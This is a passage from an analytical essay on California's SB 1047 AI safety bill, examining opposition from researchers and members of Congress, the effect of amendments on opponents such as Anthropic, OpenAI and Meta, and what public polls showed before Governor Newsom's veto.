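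As of August 2024, researchers would gain nothing from the bill until Newsom signed it, the Legislature funded the consortium, the consortium finished its report, the Legislature paid for the cluster, and someone built it. The loss they feared could come much sooner, if Meta decided not to publish its next large model.

CalCompute would not have made up for that loss either, so it did little to answer the academics' main objection. Researchers can use computing power to run and study a model only if they have its weights, and training a replacement for a frontier model could cost over $100 million. If companies had stopped publishing their best models, the cluster would have been less useful.

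People could support CalCompute without supporting the rest of the bill, as Engine's letter had shown. Gandhi noted that the bill's critics in Congress had also said they supported CalCompute. The program could also have cost universities money. A 2025 fiscal analysis from the California Legislature warned that operating a later version of it might cost UC an unknown but "potentially significant amount". This may be what Wang meant by diverted resources, although his short message to Newsom did not identify a provision.

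Later events justified the scepticism. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, revived CalCompute, but the California Legislature's *Bill Text* again makes it depend on funding, with a report due by 1 January 2027. In May 2026 the consortium still could not form because the Legislature had not provided the money. An advocacy group, the UC CalCompute Coalition, was campaigning for the funding and nominating candidates for the consortium's 14 seats. Writing CalCompute into law seems to have given these advocates a specific commitment to defend, even without a budget.

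### What the researchers stood to gain

Li had a financial interest that her Fortune article did not disclose. *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (Pillay and Booth, 2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz had funded her new $1 billion start-up. The company, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (Lovely) criticised both Fortune and the members of Congress who cited Li, because they did not mention this interest.

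Other opponents also had commercial ties. Stoica, who signed the veto petition as a Berkeley professor, co-founded Databricks and, according to The AI Conference's *Ion Stoica*, Anyscale. LeCun signed as a New York University professor while he was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

Readers deserved to know about these ties, but the ties don't show why anyone opposed the bill. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on World Labs unless it spent over 40 per cent of the money it had raised on computing for a single model. Li could still have wanted to please an investor or protect the company's future. But her claim about the kill switch was wrong and her concern about access to open models was reasonable, whoever funded her.

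Critics looked for hidden interests among the supporters too. According to a note under Bengio's article, Wiener's office had helped to arrange it. Goldman reported that the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, received money from Open Philanthropy. That funder has ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that gives high priority to the danger AI might pose to humanity. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed the supporters' campaign as "EA just doing EA things". Russell directs a Berkeley centre that works on AI safety, so greater public concern could bring it more funding. None of this shows whether the risks are real, and researchers who believe in a danger tend to work on it and accept money from people who share their concern.

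Company shares probably don't explain why most signers of the UC letter opposed the bill, since the signers included graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. They did have an interest in free access to powerful models, but they openly gave it as a reason for their opposition.

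## Why did Democrats in Congress oppose a Democratic state senator's bill?

On 7 August 2024, the day after Li's article appeared, Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener urging that the Legislature put SB 1047 aside for further study. Lofgren, from San José, was the ranking Democrat on the House Science Committee. Over the next two weeks, eight House Democrats from California asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, criticised it publicly.

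Members of Congress don't vote on state bills. Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely gave the Legislature her views on its bills, and the eight Democrats called their letter "somewhat unusual", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. But California's members had taken positions on state measures before. Members of the California Congressional Delegation (2023) wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders to support repealing Proposition 8, the state constitution's ban on same-sex marriage. In 2018, Pelosi appeared with Wiener to promote his bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally (Office of Nancy Pelosi, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, 2018).

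On both occasions, the members were supporting a state measure. Opposing a fellow Democrat's bill was much rarer. The American Prospect reported that Pelosi appeared never to have done it before in her decades in Congress.

### Two weeks of letters

In a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections but little else in the bill. She argued that the science of testing AI models was immature, that the bill neglected the harms AI was already causing, and that it would discourage open-source development. She also warned that companies might leave California or withhold their models from it. She explained that she had not written earlier because she had not expected the bill to move quickly.

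Wiener replied on 11 August that he had not heard of her concerns until his staff received the letter. He found her remark about speed "somewhat puzzling", since he had published an outline almost a year earlier.

The eight Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Besides Lofgren, the signers were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. They repeated most of Lofgren's case and concluded that the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". They wrote just before the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved major amendments, so part of the letter was soon out of date.

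Pelosi followed with a statement on 16 August. She called the bill "well-intentioned" but "ill-informed", and said the same on the radio after the Assembly passed it, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*.

On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the state Assembly. They credited Wiener with "great improvements", especially new requirements for public reporting, but still asked the Legislature to reject the bill. The Assembly passed it nine days later.

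### Should California have left the subject to Congress?

In her first letter, Lofgren mentioned that her committee had jurisdiction over AI, but she did not argue that states should leave the field to Congress. She and Eshoo made that argument to Rivas, writing that state legislatures should sometimes defer to Congress because "the federal interest is substantial", and that SB 1047 was such a case. They argued that the United States led China in AI but could lose its lead, and that only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. OpenAI had also told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government.

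Lofgren and Eshoo also doubted that a state law could work. If California discouraged people from publishing a dangerous version of a model, someone in another state could publish it and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The objection about other states applies to any state law, but California was better placed than most to act. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state, and the bill's main duties fell on the original developer before a model's release. Controls on physical tools might well prevent some attacks with weapons, but they would not prevent a cyberattack on a power grid, which the bill also aimed to do.

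Wiener answered that California had repeatedly legislated on technology when Congress had not, as with data privacy and net neutrality. Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Wiener would still have preferred "one strong federal law". Gandhi, writing for Encode, pointed out that if Congress disliked state rules, it could preempt them by passing its own law to override them.

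Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that they had fought federal preemption to protect California's privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act. Eshoo was also a leading defender of net neutrality in Congress when Pelosi said California would "lead the way" on it. Internet providers and carmakers operate nationally too, so AI's national reach can't explain why California should defer to Congress on AI. National security and foreign negotiations are better grounds for treating AI differently, but Congress had not passed a law on these risks for California to defer to.

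Congress was also unlikely to pass its own AI law soon. Lovely noted that Republicans had promised to block significant federal legislation and to reverse Biden's executive order on AI. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Lofgren said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then asked Pelosi and other opponents of the bill to lead on a national policy and suggested that they start with the whistleblower protections they had praised, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

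Newsom did not accept the argument that California should defer. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it was based on evidence. A person could also want California to defer on this bill without wanting to keep every state out of AI regulation. When House Republicans later tried to keep states out, Representative Matsui and other California members opposed them.

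### Did the testing standards exist?

Lofgren's first objection was that the bill required companies to follow voluntary guidance from industry and NIST, the federal standards agency, "which does not yet exist". Wiener replied that NIST had published a detailed draft in July, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, about general-purpose models that people could also use to cause harm. He cited a second NIST document from the same month, which identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as a concern and recommended that developers test and monitor their systems for them. Gandhi added that the bill did not require anyone to follow NIST's guidance.

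Gandhi was writing after the August amendments. The text the Senate passed in May had directed developers to follow such guidance, so Lofgren's criticism was fair to that version. Wiener also conceded that NIST had not issued its final guidance. In August 2024, the federal guidance was only a draft that NIST could still change.

Lofgren made a better point when she wrote that there were no standardised evaluations that would let a developer confirm "with confidence" that a model could cause a critical harm. A draft on best practices does not supply such a test, and Wiener did not name one. He replied that if legislators waited until the standards were completely clear, they would never pass anything. He argued that the bill's references to NIST and industry practice would let the standard improve along with the science.

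The bill did not require the confidence that Lofgren described, and its final version required only reasonable care. But developers would still have had to guess which tests a court would later find adequate. The immature science was a good reason to keep the duties flexible and the penalties cautious, but a weaker reason to impose no duties at all, since the large developers had already promised the White House that they would run safety tests.

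### Open models and hypothetical risks

Lofgren's argument about open source closely resembled Li's. She wrote that "kill switches" would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models because no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off. Wiener replied that published copies were exempt. He could have added that many start-ups were already building on closed models, which their owners could withdraw at any time.

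Lofgren's best evidence was a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. The agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models for emerging risks but not to restrict access to them for the time being. Wiener's reply did not mention the report. The advice counted against SB 1047 because the bill's liability rules could have discouraged companies from publishing weights. But it counted less than Lofgren suggested, because the agency was judging the evidence available in 2024, whereas the bill covered larger models that nobody had yet released. The bill's tests and incident reports would also have helped with monitoring.

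Wiener responded to the warning about companies leaving by writing that opponents had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law and had been wrong. But Lofgren had also warned that companies might stay and withhold their models, as Meta had just done with some of its models in Europe, and his comparison to the privacy law wasn't relevant to that concern.

Lofgren also criticized the bill for focusing on "hypothetical existential risks" and not addressing misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Wiener objected to the word "existential" because the bill was about catastrophes that would not threaten humanity's survival, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banking system. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected AI models to soon be able to create novel pathogens. This was a forecast, so Lofgren could still call the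 danger hypothetical.

Wiener answered the complaint about neglected harms much better. SB 1047 did ignore these harms, but the Legislature was addressing them in other bills. Wiener explained that Congress often combines many proposals on a subject in one large bill, whereas California considers them one by one. He listed nine other AI bills then before the Legislature, covering deepfakes, election material, automated decisions and other subjects, and counted about 30 still in progress. Newsom signed 17 AI-related laws that year, according to a lawyer quoted by Roll Call.

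### Committee, district and money

The members' arguments were mostly reasonable, but that doesn't explain why they took the unusual step of writing letters about a state bill. Lofgren gave her committee's jurisdiction as a reason. She and Eshoo had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, one of the first federal laws on AI, and the Science Committee had held 15 hearings since 2019 in which the technology's risks were a major focus. A state law covering the leading developers would have settled questions that Lofgren expected to work on in Congress. Her long involvement could have made her protective of her committee's jurisdiction, but it also gave her relevant expertise, and the letters don't show which mattered more.

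Local industry is another likely motive. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna all represented parts of Silicon Valley, and Khanna began his own statement on the bill with "As the representative from Silicon Valley" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Patashnik argues in Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024) that policies are more likely to provoke a backlash when they impose costs on a geographic group. Many of the companies and investors worried about SB 1047 were in these members' districts, although the bill did not single out any place. The motive is less convincing for the other five signers, who came from elsewhere in the state (Peters, for instance, represented San Diego).

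The American Prospect looked at the 20 largest career contributors to each of the three Silicon Valley members and added up what came from technology companies. Leading AI companies and AI investors, including their employees, had given more than $2.7 million, and software companies belonging to industry groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. The total of $4.2 million was nearly half of what all the top contributors had given, and almost $1 million of it came from Google. Lofgren's daughter also worked on Google's legal team.

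These sums are large, but they cover whole careers, and contributions from employees may just reflect where the members' constituents work. A better test would compare the three members with California Democrats who took similar amounts and did not oppose the bill. Without that comparison, the figures show long-standing ties to the industry, but not that money changed the members' position on SB 1047.

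Critics suspected Pelosi of more personal motives. According to The American Prospect, her household's 2023 holdings in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were worth between $16 million and $80 million, although safety tests would have cost very little compared with these companies' revenues. Politico reported speculation that she wanted to weaken Wiener because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied it, telling KQED that her criticism had "nothing to do with elections". Wiener entered the race in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prominent California Senator Makes Bid for Pelosi House Seat* (2025). His candidacy doesn't establish why she opposed the bill, and the eight House members had already raised the same objections.

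### Shopping for allies

There is better evidence that researchers and investors influenced what the members wrote. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that their staff "constantly communicate" about AI risks with academics, companies, open-source developers and venture capitalists, among others. An opinion piece in The Guardian said that Pelosi cited Li's article and the eight members' letter in her statement, and that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish the letter. If the partner was first, someone had given the firm an early copy, but this doesn't mean that the firm wrote or requested the letter. KQED went further and reported that AI's proponents had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to their side.

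Industry groups then used the members' letters in their lobbying. Two days after Lofgren wrote to Wiener, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised her, joined the opposition and repeated her complaint about missing NIST guidance almost word for word. The technology trade association NetChoice and its allies quoted the eight Democrats in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). Industry groups could now attribute to senior Democrats an argument that would have sounded self-interested coming from a technology company.

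This fits well with Patashnik's theory, in which, as SoRelle summarizes it, groups "shop" among the many available venues for policymakers they can persuade. Opponents of SB 1047 had lost 32–1 in the state Senate and were losing in the Assembly. Members of Congress could not change either result, but they could give a Democratic governor allies in his own party if he decided to veto the bill.

Wiener's bill regulated nationally important companies at the state level, which gave members of Congress an objection they could not have made to a federal bill. That objection probably did not cause their opposition, because most of Lofgren's other objections would also have applied to a federal version. Pelosi had campaigned for California's 2018 net neutrality bill, which also regulated a national industry. But that bill restored rules that the Trump administration had repealed, whereas in 2024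 a Democratic administration was still developing its own approach to AI.

The bill's reliance on federal guidance may have mattered more than the fact that it was a state law. Wiener used NIST's work to keep the bill flexible, but NIST had not finished that work. Lofgren's committee had helped to start it, so she could object with some authority that the bill depended on standards that weren't ready. Wiener could have avoided this objection by writing the tests into the bill, but then the Legislature would have had to write methods into law while researchers were still developing them.

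## Did amending the bill reduce the opposition?

Wiener and the Assembly revised SB 1047 five times after the Senate passed it in May. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the new versions 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. Many of the changes addressed opponents' public complaints, so a group that had fought the bill because of one clause should have softened its opposition once that clause was removed.

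The table lists each main change with the groups that had pressed for it. It uses the dates of the California Legislature's printed texts, so the amendments a committee approved on 15 August appear under 19 August.

| Text | Change | Who had pressed for it | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Models costing under $100 million to train no longer count | People in the tech industry who feared for start-ups | Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz began their campaigns two weeks later |
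| 5 June | To gain an exemption, developers need "reasonable assurance" that a model is safe, and no longer have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger | Trade associations | CalChamber called the new test impossible too |
| June and August | Developers need not be able to shut down copies they don't control | Open-source developers and CalChamber | Both stayed opposed |
| June and August | Whoever fine-tunes a model heavily enough becomes responsible for it: over 25% of the original compute, then 3 × 10^25 operations, then also over $10 million | Open-source developers; Anthropic proposed the $10 million figure | Mozilla stayed opposed; Anthropic softened |
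| 19 August | No Frontier Model Division | Anthropic; Andreessen Horowitz had attacked its powers | Anthropic softened; Andreessen Horowitz partners signed a petition for a veto |
| 19 August | No perjury penalty | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, CalChamber and Anthropic | Only Anthropic softened |
| 19 August | "Reasonable assurance" becomes "reasonable care" | Mozilla and its allies; Anthropic | Mozilla welcomed many of the changes but still warned Newsom about open source |
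| 19 August | No fines for breaking the safety rules unless there is harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Anthropic softened |

The June changes did not persuade any of the bill's registered opponents to withdraw. The Legislature's analysis for an April Senate hearing lists nine organisations against the bill. All nine were still on the list for the Assembly hearing on 18 June, along with ten more. Some of the newcomers, such as the California Land Title Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, had no obvious connection with frontier AI. They may have followed CalChamber, which was writing on behalf of a coalition. Bills also tend to attract more lobbying once they have passed one house, so the longer list doesn't mean that the amendments backfired.

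Some of the summer's changes also made the bill stricter. CalChamber had complained that the exemption for safe models was a "catch-22" because a developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but could only find out by training it. The Assembly committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption, so the full duties would apply to every covered model. The same committee made outside audits compulsory from 2028, and the August text moved the start date up to 2026. The 3 July version expanded whistleblower protections.

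### Anthropic's list of demands

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is the clearest test of whether the amendments reduced opposition, because it listed in advance the changes it wanted. In a 23 July letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised its support if legislators made all of its proposed changes, and said that it "may or may not" support a bill with only some of them.

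Its main proposal was for the state to punish companies for catastrophes instead of policing their precautions. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about whether they followed it, but they could decide what the protocol contained. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. They doubted that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models would do better. This is a good argument against detailed rules, but deterrence also works less well when the harm is catastrophic. A company that a disaster would bankrupt anyway has little more to fear from a larger penalty, and the penalty does not help people who have already died.

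The final text gave Anthropic part of what it wanted.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, penalise only a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic danger | Fines for breaking the safety rules require harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General can seek a court order earlier |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though another state agency takes over some of its powers |
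| Let the quality of a protocol count when a court judges "reasonable care" | Included |
| Remove the perjury penalty | Removed |
| Remove the rule that AI and cloud companies publish uniform prices | Removed |
| Make whoever fine-tunes a model responsible for it above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Responsibility passes above $10 million, if the fine-tuning also uses 3 × 10^25 operations |
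| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |
| Drop the identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Drop the open-ended category of other "grave" harms | Kept |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements about a protocol or breaches of it | Broader protection kept, with lighter duties for contractors |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign. It had also come to think that companies like itself could manage the burden the bill would place on them.

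Two of its remaining worries concerned the state's power to act before any harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, so officials might end up prescribing precautions indirectly. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, to enforce any part of the bill. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, which would have limited this power.

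Anthropic's change of position is the best evidence that the bill's design caused some of the opposition. The company would have had to comply with the bill, it had named the provisions it disliked before anyone removed them, and its position changed about as much as the text did. But Anthropic was an unusual critic, one that better drafting could win over because it already shared the bill's aim. It thought people might be able to use AI for serious attacks within one to three years, and it already ran a safety programme much like the one the bill required.

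In July, Anthropic attributed the broad opposition "in large part" to provisions that did little for safety, and hoped that removing them would widen the bill's support. It had an interest in saying so because it wanted those provisions removed. Legislators adopted only about half of its proposed changes, so its theory was not fully tested, but the amendments did remove the perjury penalty and the new agency, two of the provisions opponents Most often criticised. According to Maginative's *California's AI regulation bill heads to Assembly vote after major amendments*, the changes were also meant to ease the concerns of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none of the three publicly changed its position.

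### The other large developers

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. It supported the bill's focus on developing frontier models safely but opposed the bill because it wanted the federal government to regulate those models. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understood those risks. It said states could deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, or help to build data centres.

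Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the new Board of Frontier Models, it objected to them being created under state rather than federal law. It proposed no changes to the text, and no amendment could have made a California bill federal.

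Anthropic accepted that national security might "in theory" be a federal matter but doubted that Congress would act in time. It suggested that California could draw on the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body that tested models. The California Legislature's final text required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and OpenAI had endorsed a bill in Congress to strengthen the institute. The two companies therefore agreed about where the expertise should come from but disagreed about whether a state should act while Congress did not.

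Meta's position was different because the amendments only partly solved its main problem. A week before the August changes, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the *Los Angeles Times* editorial board that Meta agreed with the goals Wiener described but that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix" (*Los Angeles Times*, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). Meta declined to discuss the new amendments.

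McKinley had a point. The amendments addressed most of the worries of people who fine-tuned models, but they could not do the same for Meta, because someone had to remain responsible for what Meta released. The move to reasonable care helped, but Meta would still have had to guard against cheap modifications by strangers, the burden it had complained about in June. Its continued opposition is consistent with that burden being its real objection, but also with its wanting no bill at all.

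Less is known about the other companies. Before the August amendments, The Markup reported that Google and Microsoft had sent lawmakers long letters, and it counted both among the bill's opponents. Later in August, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint still listed Google among the companies that had expressed concerns to Wiener.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building frontier models, said in late August that California should probably pass the bill, but the amendments are unlikely to have been the reason. According to the California Legislature's June analysis, he had signed a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, a far more drastic step than anything in SB 1047.

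### Improved, but still unacceptable

Several opponents acknowledged that the bill had improved but still opposed it. In June CalChamber credited Wiener with "important steps" towards meeting the open-source community's concerns, but said the bill still made the AI business too risky in California. Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo wrote on 19 August that the changes had added flexibility and clarity, but that "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" remained. They had studied the amendments, since they attached a memo about them by the House Science Committee's staff. The other six Democrats who had asked for a veto four days earlier did not sign this second letter, so it doesn't show what they thought of the new text.

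The coalition letter that the R Street Institute published on 27 August was more categorical. R Street, a free-market think tank, signed it with the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. They accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but held that no amendment could fix its fundamental problem, which was that "it regulates model development instead of misuse".

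This was correct on its own terms. By August the bill tied fines to actual harm or an imminent threat, and it no longer made developers specify all their tests before training. Both changes brought it closer to what the coalition wanted. But the duties still fell on whoever built the model, and putting them only on people who misused it would have required a different bill. At least two of the signers, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, had opposed SB 1047 since June or earlier, so their letter is poor evidence of how an undecided reader would have seen the amended text.

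Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford institute that Fei-Fei Li co-directs, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the changes "appear to be more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies and did little for universities or open-source developers. The charge about optics is unfair, because the new limit on fines was a substantial concession. His point about universities and open-source developers is stronger, because researchers who feared that Meta would stop publishing its models gained little when the amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division. Wiener had also said openly that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, which gave critics another reason to call the bill a deal with large developers.

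### Why the concessions won so few people over

The amendments came late, which was part of the problem. Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated" the damage done by unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". The perjury clause, for example, stayed in the bill for eight weeks after Y Combinator began warning founders about jail, and by then the start-up campaign was well under way. Wiener told a Y Combinator audience in July that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, so he could probably have made that concession earlier too. He may have had reason to wait, since opponents who get one concession often ask for another.

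Most opponents had also never offered to drop their opposition in exchange for amendments. Of the 21 organisations on the opposing side in June, 19 registered plain opposition. Only BSA, which represents software companies, and California Life Sciences, a trade group, registered as "oppose unless amended". An organisation that has set no terms loses nothing by staying opposed when a bill improves. These opponents could also gain by holding out, because Newsom had warned legislators in May against overregulating AI and might veto whatever they passed.

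Some of the opponents' arguments addressed the bill as it stood before it was amended. OpenAI relied on Lofgren's letter of 7 August and the House Democrats' letter of 15 August, both of which predated the amended text. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), which called for a veto on 22 August, cited the same Lofgren letter and a statement by Representative Khanna from 13 August in its footnotes. The R Street coalition wrote that developers would have to "provide 'reasonable care' that their models won't create harm". This used the amended bill's phrase but treated it as the old requirement to provide assurance about a result. Reasonable care concerns how a developer acts, so a careful developer could meet the new standard even if something went wrong.

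Haste explains some of this, since the amended text came out on 19 August, only two days before OpenAI's letter and three before the U.S. Chamber's. But both organisations objected mainly to a state acting before the federal government did. They could have made that argument about any version of the bill, so they had little need to keep up with the drafting.

A few concessions even gave opponents something new to object to. The $100 million threshold protected start-ups, but applying it meant pricing computing power at the "average market prices" of cloud computing. The R Street coalition objected that cloud customers negotiate individual discounts, so nobody could reliably calculate an average. This problem would have affected only developers near the threshold, and the bill let them make their own reasonable assessment of the cost.

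Narrowing the bill to a few large companies created a more serious problem. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms might influence the regulators to protect their own power. They wanted small firms to have a way to meet the same requirements safely. Chamber of Progress had argued since April that the bill would entrench the largest companies. Wiener could hardly satisfy both these critics and the start-up founders, because the founders objected to any chance that the bill would cover them.

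The Senate voted on the amended bill on 29 August. It was easier on developers in most respects than the version senators had passed in May, yet the votes against it rose from one to nine. The amendments probably did not cause that increase, which followed three months of campaigning against the bill, and they may have kept it smaller. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the *Los Angeles Times* that some of the August changes might make the bill more likely to pass, and the Assembly did pass it. Nobody can know how the May text would have done there. Wiener needed the amendments to keep a majority of legislators, and they were enough for that, although nearly all of the organised opponents still opposed the bill.

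## Why did public support not save the bill from a veto?

After the Senate's final vote on 29 August, Newsom had a month to sign or veto SB 1047. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the bill's supporters were six votes short in the Assembly, where 48 members had voted for it. They could still tell Newsom that the public wanted the bill, because nearly every poll found large majorities in favour. The exception was a poll that CalChamber promoted, in which 28 per cent of voters supported the bill.

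### What the polls asked

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which began three days before the Senate's first vote. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran four polls of Californians. It published the first as *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the second as *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*, and the fourth as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The American Prospect reported the third in late August.

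YouGov conducted the only national poll, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), for Economic Security Project Action, whose California branch was a sponsor of the bill. The poll that CalChamber promoted came from the consultancy Bold Decision, and *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the poll's full wording.

| Dates in 2024 | Pollster | Sample | What the question described | Support | Oppose |
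|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters | Safety duties only | 77% | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Safety duties, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Arguments from both sides | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Rosenblatt | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines for start-ups and companies leaving | 28% | 46% |
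| August | AIPI | California voters | Arguments from both sides | 70% | – |
| 11–13 September | YouGov | 1,136 registered US voters | Safety duties only | 78% | 12% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides, worded with a critic of the bill | 62% | 25% |

The Binder and YouGov questions had nearly the same wording. Both described companies testing powerful systems and adding "reasonable safeguards" if a system could help someone shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, without mentioning any costs or critics. The results were also nearly identical, although one poll covered California and the other the whole country, and a summer of campaigning took place between them. Most respondents were probably reacting to the description they had just read rather than to anything they already knew about the bill.

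CalChamber's poll was one-sided in the other direction. In an earlier question, CalChamber told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The question about SB 1047 described a new state agency, "small startup companies" paying tens of millions of dollars in fines, and businesses leaving the state, but not what the bill was meant to prevent.

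Denise Davis of CalChamber told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill. The bill did allow large fines, and the version then before the Assembly still created the Frontier Model Division. But under the final penalty caps, a company could have faced a fine of that size only if it had spent far more on computing than a small start-up can afford. Even with this wording, opponents fell short of a majority.

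AIPI's July question included arguments for and against the bill, including the warning that it would hurt small and open-source developers most. Support was higher in both August polls, but the rise from 59 to 65 per cent could be chance, because each of the first two polls had a margin of error of about five points. Opposition rose by about as much, while fewer people said they were unsure.

The September AIPI poll is the best guide to opinion in California because Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation, helped to write it. Respondents were first given a description of the bill and a short argument from each side, and 62 per cent supported it while 25 per cent opposed it. After fuller arguments, 54 per cent agreed more with the supporters and 28 per cent with the opponents. The gap narrowed to 48 per cent against 33 after AIPI named prominent people on each side,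 such as Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, against it. The later questions asked which side people agreed with, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but support seems to have weakened as people heard more about the opposition.

The sponsors emphasised a YouGov poll in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted Newsom to sign the bill. The poll gave people only two choices, "sign it" or "reject it". When AIPI asked Californians a similar question in July and let them say they were unsure, 52 per cent wanted him to sign, 14 per cent wanted a veto and 34 per cent were unsure. Among those who chose a side, 79 per cent wanted him to sign. The lack of an "unsure" option in the YouGov poll could therefore account for almost all of the difference between the two results, although the polls sampled different populations.

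YouGov also found that CalCompute, the public computing centre the bill would create, made the bill less popular. After hearing about it, only 72 per cent of respondents wanted Newsom to sign, and strong support for signing fell from 51 to 39 per cent. Among Republicans, overall support fell from 71 to 59 per cent. The part of the bill meant to attract researchers and start-ups may have put off some of the voters who liked the safety rules.

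### Did voters care enough to matter?

In the Binder poll, 55 per cent strongly supported the proposal, and 61 per cent called AI safety rules a very important priority for California. These answers suggest strong feelings, but the pollsters did not make respondents choose between AI and housing, crime or the cost of living, which made it easy to call AI safety rules important.

AIPI came closer to measuring political weight in its July poll, when it asked how people would vote if their state representative supported SB 1047. Thirty-eight per cent said they would be more likely to vote for that representative and 16 per cent less likely, but the largest group, 47 per cent, said it would make no difference. Neither this poll nor YouGov's included a question on whether people had already heard of the bill. In its press release for the July poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly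 Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, AIPI described AI as "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

Newsom also had less reason than a legislator to fear California voters, because he was in his second and last term as governor. Voters said they would hold him responsible if he vetoed the bill and an AI catastrophe followed, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. But that would worry him only to the extent that he thought such a catastrophe was likely.

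### Who asked him to sign

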